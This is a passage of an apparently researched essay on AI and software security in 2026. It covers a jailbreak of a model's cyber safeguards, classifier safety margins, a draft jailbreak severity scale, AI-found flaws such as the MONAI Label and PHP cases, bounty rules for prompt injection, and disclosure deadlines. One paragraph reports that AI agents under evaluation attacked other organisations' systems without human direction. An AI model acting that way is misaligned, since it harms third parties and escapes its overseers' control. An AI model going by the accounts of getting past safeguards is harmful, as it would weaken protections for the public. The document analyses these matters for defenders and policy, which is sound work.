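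Anthropic had shown the research to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work. Defenders need a model to repair faulty code, explain the repair and write tests to confirm that it worked. She thought the ability could not be removed without making the model worse at this work. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, but by her account they had not read the research, so their support is better evidence about the value of such models to defenders than about this finding.

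Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the flaws in the report but weaker evidence about the technique. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. This makes a model's answers easy to check, but weaker models can be expected to do well on such code too. To find out whether the technique unlocked abilities unique to Mythos-class models, someone would have to try it on flaws that other models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, and the government, which ran its own tests, has not published a result that contradicts this.

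Whether the finding was a jailbreak depends on what the safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic had deliberately set them to block many requests it considered harmless. Someone who gets one of those requests through has bypassed the safeguards but has not necessarily obtained anything dangerous.

### The safety margin and its price

A classifier has to sort requests that look much the same whether an attacker or a defender sends them. Anthropic therefore blocks requests that look harmful and also a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. If an attacker slightly disguises a harmful request, it may then still be blocked.

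Suppose 100,000 requests about code include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier gives each request a risk score. With a high threshold, it blocks 80 of the harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks 100 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one, mainly because harmful requests are rare.

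Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's earlier production classifier refused about 0.05% of traffic, but the two rates are not directly comparable because that classifier covered fewer topics and a session can contain many requests.

The negotiations over the model's return widened the margin further. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's first changes did not satisfy the NSA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and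 Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report, and it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the official's account, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this gap closed.

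Someone who keeps trying can still get past a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt is independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, so it does not measure how well the classifier handles a new one.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that defenders do this kind of work every day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. They get a weaker model whenever a classifier misjudges their requests, while attackers can use foreign or downloadable models. She also expected other American companies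 to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid export controls. OpenAI did hold back GPT-5.6 while it discussed the release with the government.

Her argument is strongest for flaws that any good model can find, because blocking Fable 5 doesn't stop anyone from finding them. It is weaker for flaws that only Fable 5 could find, because a block might give defenders time. However, a classifier usually has to decide whether to block before anyone knows which kind of flaw the code contains.

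### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Nobody had an agreed way to say how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic proposed one when it brought Fable 5 back, and started developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
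- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The four scores add up to a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

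Here is one way to score the Amazon finding, using the accounts that Anthropic and Moussouris gave.

| Criterion | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration | Zero |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws, all of them known or planted | Low to medium |
| Ease of weaponisation | The requests were simple, but turning the answers into test scripts took several manual steps | Medium |
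| Discoverability | The technique was easy to find, and the press had described it within days | Highest |

The result is CJS-0 because the first score, capability gain, is zero. The other three scores therefore have no effect, even though this jailbreak was easy to find and repeat. If the capability gain were slightly above zero, they would count and the finding would rank higher. The government and Anthropic were in effect disagreeing about that one score, and the scale would not have settled the disagreement without tests on harder flaws.

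The exploit demonstration also complicates Anthropic's account. In a more detailed post on the draft, Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. It treats finding flaws that other models can find as a low-risk use, which the classifiers block only as part of the safety margin, and developing exploits as a high-risk use, which Fable 5 is specifically meant to block. One of the answers in Amazon's report therefore arguably went beyond the safety margin, though weaker models could produce it too.

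Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used Java software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored high if it had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe on this scale when other companies release stronger models, even though attackers as a whole are then better equipped.

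The draft also lists reasons to raise a score, including that no fix is likely soon because the jailbreak relies on a basic ability of the model. Moussouris made the same point about the Amazon finding and concluded that there was nothing to fix. A reviewer who accepted her premise but considered the ability dangerous could use it to justify a higher level.

Four days before Anthropic's proposal, CNAS suggested its own four criteria: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, and "unlocks" covers how dangerous the answers are and whether people could get them elsewhere. Depth, which has no counterpart in Anthropic's draft, measures whether the jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, in long tasks that the model carries out by itself. This matters a great deal for hacking. CNAS also wanted CAISI and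 the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. In June, the public comparison with weaker models came from Anthropic itself.

Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the Amazon finding was minor at most but objected to one company writing the rules for its competitors. It noted that OpenAI was missing from the list of partners and doubted that Chinese developers would follow an American standard.

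### After the return

Days later, on 4 July, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported that the researcher Vitto Rivabella had got past the new safeguards. The result was weaker than the headline suggests, because Rivabella needed a long series of exchanges, described the outcome as partly successful, and found the system difficult to bypass reliably. The answers included disinformation and potentially harmful material, but the method was not a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak when they ran their fixed set of known attacks on Fable 5.

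Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In its tests, biology-related blocks fell by about 85%. People could now ask about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for much of their research.

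Fable 5.1 was available to the public by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic reported that its hacking safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests than before, partly because users were now allowed to have the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Some of the reduction therefore comes from the rule change rather than a more accurate classifier.

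Less than three months after the government restricted Fable 5 because it would find flaws in software, Anthropic was offering that ability to the public as a feature.

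## AI systems as finders of flaws, 2026

AI systems were finding flaws in real programs well before Fable 5. Google's Big Sleep agent reported its first zero-days in 2024, when people still planned most of the work. By the middle of 2025 an agent called XBOW was searching programs by itself. Companies received 886 of its reports through the bug bounty platform HackerOne and judged 72% of them genuine, although XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them.

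In November 2026, Lbath and colleagues used public records to test the expectation that cheap searching would bring many old flaws to light and speed up both fixes and attacks. They found many more flaws coming to light, but almost no change in how quickly makers fix them or attackers use them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

According to an Anthropic report cited by Lbath and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws rated high or critical by April 2026, with almost no human help. By May, independent firms had assessed 1,752 of the findings and confirmed 90.6%. Some of the flaws were in code that experts had examined for years and tested with fuzzers (programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail), so neglect cannot explain why those flaws took so long to find.

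That confirmation rate is higher than maintainers were used to. In 2025 the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found most AI-written reports invalid, and only about 5% of all the reports curl received that year were valid. In October 2026 he described a high volume of good reports.

Mythos Preview also used public patches to write working exploits for browser engines within hours. Releasing a patch may therefore show attackers how to target everyone who has not installed it yet.

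Keeping Mythos Preview from the public probably delayed wide access to similar capabilities by only a few months. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. In Anthropic's comparison, it built complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues found that downloadable models typically reach closed models' scores on twelve security benchmarks about eight months later.

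### What changed in the public records

Lbath and colleagues collected 503 statements by AI companies, software makers, government agencies and researchers about what AI would do to software security, and checked the common predictions against a decade of data. They used 304,028 CVE records published since 2018. They worked out a flaw's age from the date of the release that introduced it, where they could find that date. To measure how long fixes took, they sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers. Their data on attacks came from the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

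| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 (2025) | 89,749 |
| Share with a high or critical rating | 46% (2025) | 56% (July to October) |
| Severe flaws at least ten years old, per month | 2025 rate | 6 to 11 times the 2025 rate (July to October) |
| People and groups credited as finders, January to October | 3,987 (2025) | 10,326 |
| Median time from report to fix | 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 | Same range |
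| Median time from CVE record to listed attack | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 | Same range |

In January, TechTarget's *News brief* (2026) projected between 57,600 and 79,680 records for the whole year, but the count passed the top of that range in October. There were 16,949 records that month, compared with 4,302 in January. Records in which makers and projects report flaws in their own products rose 2.8-fold, although they had never grown more than 1.3-fold in a year between 2019 and 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, rose only 1.6-fold. Makers have always had access to their own code, so the difference suggests that they have gained the most from the new tools so far.

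Lbath and colleagues warn that the share of the increase due to AI is unknown. The catalogue credits an AI system with the discovery in 268 records for 2025 and in 2,290 for January to October 2026, a difference that accounts for only about 4% of the increase. But most records list no tool, so the true share could be far higher. AI is probably the main cause, since the increase came when these tools became good and affected every type of flaw. However, two thirds of the increase came from six of the organisations that issue records, so changes in how a few of them work could also have contributed.

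Among a fixed set of issuers, the share of flaws rated high or critical rose by about four percentage points a year, from 38% in 2023 to 46% in 2025. It then jumped eleven points to 57%, about seven points more than if the earlier trend had continued. Flaws in records that name an AI finder were rated no more severe than others from the same issuers.

Lbath and colleagues could date most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3% of those in other software, so their figure for old flaws covers only part of all software. Most of the increase in old flaws came from the general rise in reports. But old flaws' share of the dated flaws also rose by six to nine percentage points, so searchers were finding older flaws as well as reporting more.

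First-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. AI tools could explain the rise if they let people with little experience find real flaws, though someone who reports under a new name also counts as a first-time finder.

### Why the time to fix did not move

The median time to fix covers only fixed flaws. If a maker fixes 100 reported flaws in about 100 days each, then receives reports of 900 more and fixes none of them, the median is still about 100 days.

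Projects seem to fix a smaller share of reports when they receive them in bulk. By early November 2026, maintainers had fixed 464 of the 1,871 flaws that Anthropic reported after an outside firm's review and 165 of the 3,216 it reported directly, though some of those reports were probably too recent for a fix. By contrast, maintainers had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws that Google's Big Sleep team reported. Lbath and colleagues found a similar gap before AI, with Linux developers fixing within 90 days only 26% of the bugs that an automated fuzzing service reported. The programmes differ in what they search and how serious the flaws are, so the number of reports may not be the only reason for the gap.

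The Zero Day Initiative's figures also show early signs of strain. The median in the most recent quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series and above the programme's 120-day deadline, but this is based on 28 cases from six weeks. Chrome, by contrast, fixed flaws from reports that named an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days, faster than those from other outside reports.

### Mandiant's time to exploit

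Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell from 63 days to 5 in 2023 and to minus 7 in 2025. It counts something different from the measure behind the finding that attacks have not sped up, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

| | Mandiant | Lbath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Release of the fix | Publication of the CVE record |
| End | First attack that anyone observed | Day CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
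| Average | Mean | Median |
| Flaws included | Flaws with an observed attack | Flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the record |

A mean of minus 7 days and a median of 5 days from CISA's dates can both be right. For example, if attackers use ten flaws, and attack two of them 55 days before the fix and the other eight 5 days after it, the mean is (8 × 5 − 2 × 55) / 10, or minus 7 days, and the median is 5 days. If the CVE records appear with the fixes and CISA lists each flaw as soon as it can, CISA's dates also give a median of 5 days, because the two early attacks count as about zero.

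The mean alone does not show that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists, since nobody does so in the example. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) draws that conclusion for Mandiant. AI cannot explain the fall from 63 days to 5, because it happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

The flat median also has a weakness, because it leaves out the months with the most new records. Lbath and colleagues needed time to see whether an attack would follow, so their attack figures stop with records published in mid-July 2026.

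Probing for some flaws begins within hours of disclosure. PraisonAI is an open-source framework for running several AI agents together, and an older server included with it had its login check switched off. The project published an advisory at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026, when a fixed version was already available. The cloud security company Sysdig recorded the first request aimed at the flaw at 17:40, less than four hours later, according to The Hacker News' *PraisonAI CVE-2026-44338 Auth Bypass Targeted Within Hours of Disclosure* (2026). An automated scanner requested the server's list of agents without logging in and received it. It did not run any of the agents, so this was a check for vulnerable servers and not yet a harmful attack. A flaw can be probed in this way on the day it is published and never be added to CISA's catalogue.

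### MONAI Label

Research teams use MONAI Label, a free server program, to label medical images and train AI models on them. In September 2026 an attacker's AI agents found and exploited a flaw in it that nobody had reported.

Amazon's security researchers learned of this on 10 September, when they found a server that the attacker had mistakenly left open to the internet without a password. It was running Cairn, an open-source program that directs AI agents in security testing, and the researchers could read the instructions and everything the agents had done. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026), the operator had supplied a list of addresses at East Asian universities and one goal, to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. Amazon linked the operator to China with moderate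 confidence.

The agents failed at first, spending about 16 hours on one university's database and more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of user name and password at another target. On a third target they recognised the program MONAI Label, listed the functions it offered over the network, and tested the one for uploading files. The program did not check the names of uploaded files, so a name could include a path to a different folder. About 11 minutes after they began to list the functions, the agents could write files where they wanted. In a later session they planted a file that Python loads whenever it starts, then triggered a training task that ran Python, which gave them full control of the server. A person intervened in one session to give the agents a route into a second university's network.

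Amazon called the MONAI Label flaw a zero-day with high confidence because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day*. Infobae's *Amazon identifica falla en un software médico* (2026) reports that the latest release, 0.8.5, dated from 2024, so the flaw had been there for at least 20 months, although the search that found it took only minutes. Path traversal, the class of flaw involved, is old and well known, and MONAI Label doesn't require a login by default. The flaw probably went unnoticed for so long because few people had ever examined such a specialised research tool. Cheap agents could shorten the lag for many obscure programs that human experts would have no reason to spend a day on.

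Fixing the flaw took much longer than finding it. The developers added a correction to the public source code on 19 October and published an advisory on 18 November. They released a corrected version, 0.8.6, on 22 November (Mynavi News, *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告*, 2026). For 34 days, anyone who read the source code could see what the flaw was, but ordinary users had no corrected version to install. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 23 November and gave federal agencies three days to patch it (Constantin, *US tells agencies to patch a flaw hackers’ AI agents found*, 2026).

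MONAI Label also shows how the two measures of time to exploit differ. The time from the advisory to CISA's listing was five days. The time from the release of the fix to the first attack was about minus 74 days, because the attack came first.

Attackers using these tools do not typically succeed in eleven minutes. The security company NorForge found that about one in ten tasks on the Cairn servers it examined reached its goal, and that the successful ones took just under 23 hours on average. Palo Alto Networks described 25 Cairn operations, 10 of which succeeded, mostly through weak passwords, faulty logins and publicly known flaws. Help Net Security describes the MONAI Label attack as the fourth report of Cairn in real attacks in about two months.

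In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating targeted other organisations' systems without human direction, and found and exploited previously unknown flaws in them over days to weeks. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and one of the organisations affected, confirmed this.

### The PHP emergency fixes

An estimated 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, each rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

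The cause was how PHP handles running out of memory. When that happens during a request, PHP jumps straight to its clean-up code, sometimes before it has finished building a piece of data. The unfinished data stays in memory, and later code treats it as complete. An attacker who controls what is in that memory can take over the program. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that the flaws go back to PHP 5.4 and that at least one of them affects every version released in the previous decade.

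PHP's maintainers had known about the weakness since 2024, but they did not see a way to exploit it and could not agree on a fix that would keep existing extensions working. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July 2026, at the PHP Foundation's request. On 11 August, Calif researcher Ryan Austin identified an exploitable flaw, and OpenAI's own researchers found it the same day. According to Calif's timeline, as reported in OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026), Austin found possible routes of attack by 1 August and sent a working demonstration on 14 August.

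Another security company, Wiz, found the problem by accident. Its researcher Sagi Tzadik had asked an AI agent to check whether a weakness in WordPress, a program for running websites, also affected a rival called Drupal. Eight hours later the agent reported that it did not, but that it had found a problem in PHP itself. UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early* reports that Tzadik at first thought the model was wrong. People needed several more days to confirm and reproduce the flaw.

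The discovery of this flaw is hard to date. Someone noticed the weakness in 2024, but it became a practical security flaw only when searchers could turn it into an attack. Tzadik said the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Better tools can therefore create work for defenders even in unchanged code, by making it possible to exploit bugs that maintainers had reasonably put aside.

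Three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. RAND estimated that other people find 5.7% of secret zero-days each year, which implies about a 0.7% chance that someone else would find a given flaw in six weeks. The comparison is not quite fair, because PHP is a famous target, OpenAI and Calif were working together, and Wiz also used GPT-5.6 Sol. But researchers who use similar models may well find the same flaws. That would undermine coordinated disclosure, because keeping a flaw private for 90 days protects users only if nobody else is likely to find it in that time. Linux developers now ask finders to treat any bug they discovered with AI as already public.

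In this case, the flaw did not stay secret until the fix was released. Repairing PHP took two months, partly because the fix required major changes to its engine, and the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. On 17 October, four days before the release, Amazon saw someone try the exploit on one of its decoy servers, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). It is unclear how the attacker knew about the flaw. After details leaked, the developers brought the release forward by a day. The network company Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of exploit attempts in the first 45 minutes after publication, and later millions.

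Few of those attempts seem to have worked. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack by 24 October. An attacker must know the exact version of PHP, and servers place code at random positions in memory, which makes a remote attack unreliable. But Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of PHP installations ran versions that no longer receive official fixes, so attackers have plenty of time to improve their exploits.

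### Whether the surge will end

Some practitioners expect the surge of reports to end once AI has searched the existing code. The security consultant Jake Williams said of the PHP flaws that more old bugs would surface, but "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". Others argue that fixing bugs one at a time will never remove them all. The disagreement is partly about whether flaws are sparse or plentiful, which Rescorla and Ozment debated twenty years earlier.

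The records were still rising in October 2026, and Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that flaws were running out in the code they could date. This is weak evidence against an eventual decline, because reports also rise early in a surge that later ends.

Suppose existing software contains 10,000 hidden flaws. Each week, searchers find 0.1% of them, or 10, and developers add 10 new ones, so the total stays the same. AI then raises the share found each week to 1%.

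| Time since AI search began | Hidden flaws | Found per week |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 10,000 | 10 |
| First week | 10,000 | 100 |
| One year | 6,300 | 63 |
| Two years | 4,200 | 42 |
| Five years | 1,700 | 17 |

The surge ends slowly, and the number of flaws found each week settles at the number developers add, which is 10 in this calculation. If they write three times as much code with AI and make mistakes at the same rate, it settles at 30, three times the level before the surge. Better models can restart the surge. If a model that finds 5% of the remaining flaws each week arrives after a year, the weekly number jumps from 63 to about 320. The calculation leaves out bugs like PHP's, which count as remaining flaws only when a tool becomes able to exploit them.

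This makes it more plausible that existing code will run out of flaws to find than that the numbers will return to their old level. One small reason for caution is that, within days of its emergency release, PHP published an advisory for a related flaw in the fully patched versions.

The surge may also end at different times for different classes of flaw. Czarniak argues that AI agents search best where a test gives a clear result. If an agent tries to corrupt a program's memory and the program crashes, the crash confirms the flaw without a person's help. A missing permission check is harder to test for because the result depends on who should have access, which companies often haven't written down. If Czarniak is right, browsers and operating systems would run out of memory flaws first, while permission flaws, which made up a large part of OpenClaw's advisories, would last longer. The 2026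 records do not show this split yet, since reports rose for every type of flaw.

Of the flaws that Anthropic reported directly to maintainers, 95% were still unfixed in early November, and an attacker with a similar model could find many of them. Those projects could remain at risk long after the surge in discovery ends.

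## Reporting programmes and staged release

Software companies have long invited outsiders to report flaws and released new versions to a few users first. AI companies use both practices to manage the delay between deploying a system and discovering its flaws. Reporting programmes work best for flaws in code, which an engineer can confirm and repair, and AI companies often reject reports about a model's behaviour.

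### What AI companies accept as a flaw

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* covers the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, drawn from product lists by the market research company Gartner, and uses archived copies to trace changes in the policies back to 2018. In the latest data, from 2025, 36% of the companies had no public way to report a flaw. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the other 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often these companies' policies accept or exclude some of the main types of AI flaw.

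| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without permission | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but companies seem to prefer flaws that they can describe by what an attacker gains, such as someone else's data. Eight companies excluded some AI flaws because the finder could not show a real impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because nobody could reproduce the problem reliably. Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to fix completely. This reasoning is fair when a jailbroken chatbot only swears at its user, but much weaker when its answer helps the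 user build a weapon.

Excluding jailbreaks from a paid reporting programme does not stop people from finding them, but it changes where the reports go. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google wants people to report harmful content through the in-product feedback button, because that records the model version and the context. Those details are useful, but people who use the button are not paid, and their reports leave no public date for measuring how long a flaw took to find.

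A company may also fix flaws that its policy does not cover. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, patched a prompt injection flaw even though its policy did not mention AI.

Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the study stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Companies responded much faster to jailbreaks and prompt injection, which became widely known after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Seven companies changed their rules on AI in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024. They probably responded faster because anyone with a ChatGPT account could try a jailbreak, whereas model extraction mostly concerned specialists.

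The researchers date the first acceptance of prompt injection even earlier, to a 2020 note from the software company Asana. That date is probably wrong, since Willison didn't coin the term until September 2022.

OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty programme for safety problems in March. It pays for prompt injections that make a user's agent do something harmful or leak private data, if the attack works at least half the time. An injection that works one time in ten would not qualify, although an attacker who exposed 1,000 agents to it would hijack about 100 of them. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in private campaigns on particular dangers such as biological weapons.

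Rewards have also risen. Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws by October 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for flaws of medium severity or above, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). OpenAI also plans short campaigns with extra money for testing newly launched features. These campaigns could shorten the discovery lag by drawing people to a feature before anyone has examined it.

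### Legal protection for testers

Testing an AI product for jailbreaks usually means breaking its terms of service. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, published a summary of research on seven leading developers, none of which gave outside testers comprehensive protection. Companies often blocked research through their terms or suspended people who reported flaws. The researchers proposed safe harbours, promises not to punish people who test in good faith.

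The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. But CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, said the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

In January, HackerOne (2026) published a voluntary standard safe harbour for AI testing. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against testers, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support testers if someone else sues them. This covers only AI systems they own or control. Many AI products run on another company's model, so the maker of a product may be unable to authorise tests of the model, which is the most important part. The tester may not even know whose model it is. *Abuse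 Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* recommends that such companies either forward reports to the model's maker or disclose which AI services they use.

CyberScoop also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic keep tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides which of them to use, and some members work as few as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic lets researchers publish what they find but asks them to agree on the timing.

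### Whether outside finders help

The best evidence on bug bounties comes from web browsers. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, analysed 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders sent in 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

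Outsiders and the browsers' own engineers tended to find different kinds of flaws. Google's staff most often reported code that reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory the program has already released. The groups also differed in which parts of the browsers they covered and how severe their findings were. These differences suggest that outsiders helped, which could not be concluded from the numbers alone because the engineers might have found the same flaws.

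Attackers differed from both groups. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws that attackers had exploited. All of them affected the stable version that ordinary people install, compared with 79% of outsiders' reports. About 71% of the exploited flaws were high severity, against 45% of the reported ones. Atefi and colleagues suggest that bounties should steer outsiders towards the flaws that attackers prefer, though 37 cases is a small sample. Reports on development versions are also useful, since they can lead to a fix before the flaw reaches most users.

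Atefi and colleagues also measured how often a second person independently reported the same flaw. In stable versions, this happened to 8.6% of flaws in Chromium and 9.3% in Firefox. The second report usually came within days of the first, and the chance of one then fell quickly but never reached zero. They conclude that a limited number of flaws are easy to find and that the others may remain hidden for a long time.

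These were all flaws in code, so the results may not apply to a model's behaviour. But Anthropic's paid testers found four universal jailbreaks in one of its classifier systems, which suggests that outsiders can help find flaws in behaviour too. About one in six of the first 140 reports on Google's generative AI products led to a change, a similar rate to its other programmes, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

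AI tools have since made reports easy to write, but someone still has to check them. The curl project ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many unreliable reports, many of them written with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its programme in July into a public one and a private one. OpenAI now pays a 15% bonus for a demonstration that its engineers can reproduce. Lbath and colleagues advise funders to spend more on reviewing and repairing flaws than on finding more.

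### The 90-day disclosure period

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the maker to fix a flaw, but if the maker misses the deadline, attackers learn about a flaw they can still exploit. Google (2015) extended the 90-day deadline used by Project Zero, its team of flaw-finders, to the rest of the company. It argued that attackers invest considerably more in finding flaws than defenders do, so the most skilled attackers often already know about a flaw in a prominent product. The deadline seems to have worked well. Makers fixed 351 of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021, according to Lbath and colleagues, although Project Zero sends fewer and better reports than most.

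Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days made sense while others were unlikely to find it. RAND estimated the chance that someone else finds a given flaw at 5.7% a year, or about 1.4% in 90 days. If AI tools raised the chance to 50% within six weeks, it would be about 77% within 90 days, and 39% even with a 30-day deadline.

Nobody knows how often different people now find the same flaw, but some cases suggest that this has become much more common for easy flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes how the researcher Himanshu Anand told an online shop that attackers could buy expensive goods for nothing. The shop replied that ten others had reported the same flaw over six weeks. The three reports of the PHP flaw are stronger evidence because that flaw was much harder to find.

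In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic, two of the most prominent finders of security flaws, changed their disclosure policies within three days of each other. Silvanovich (2026) announced Project Zero's new policy in *Policy and Disclosure*, and Anthropic followed with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
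| Earlier deadline | 90 days, plus 30 for users to install the fix | 90 days |
| New deadline | 90 days in total, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | 30 days for severe flaws and 45 for others, for reports from January 2027 |
| Wait after a fix before publishing details | None | 30 days, previously 45 |
| Effect of severity | None | Shorter deadline |

Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity determines how much harm it can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days because attackers can now work out a flaw almost immediately by studying its fix. Anthropic's wait makes sense only if some attackers still depend on the published details. The evidence on that is mixed. Demonstrations suggest that attacks could be faster, but recorded attacks have not sped up accordingly.

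Makers whom Project Zero consulted objected that an abrupt change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also said strict deadlines might lead makers to fix Project Zero's findings before more dangerous flaws reported by others, and that makers who could not meet the deadlines might stop trying. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the researcher Marcus Hutchins similarly warned that volunteer maintainers would "burn out and give up".

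These concerns are reasonable, because a typical fix still takes more than three months. Unless makers work much faster, a 30-day deadline will make many flaws public before there is a fix. Anthropic says it will supply a fix or workaround with its reports where it can, agree on a pace before sending a project many reports, and allow longer for critical infrastructure. Project Zero is shortening its deadline in steps for the same reason.

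AI companies have also taken longer than 30 days to fix flaws, even in products that run on their own servers. OpenAI took 81 days to fix the ZombieAgent flaws in ChatGPT, and Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. Under a 30-day disclosure deadline, the ZombieAgent flaws would have been public for 51 days before the fix.

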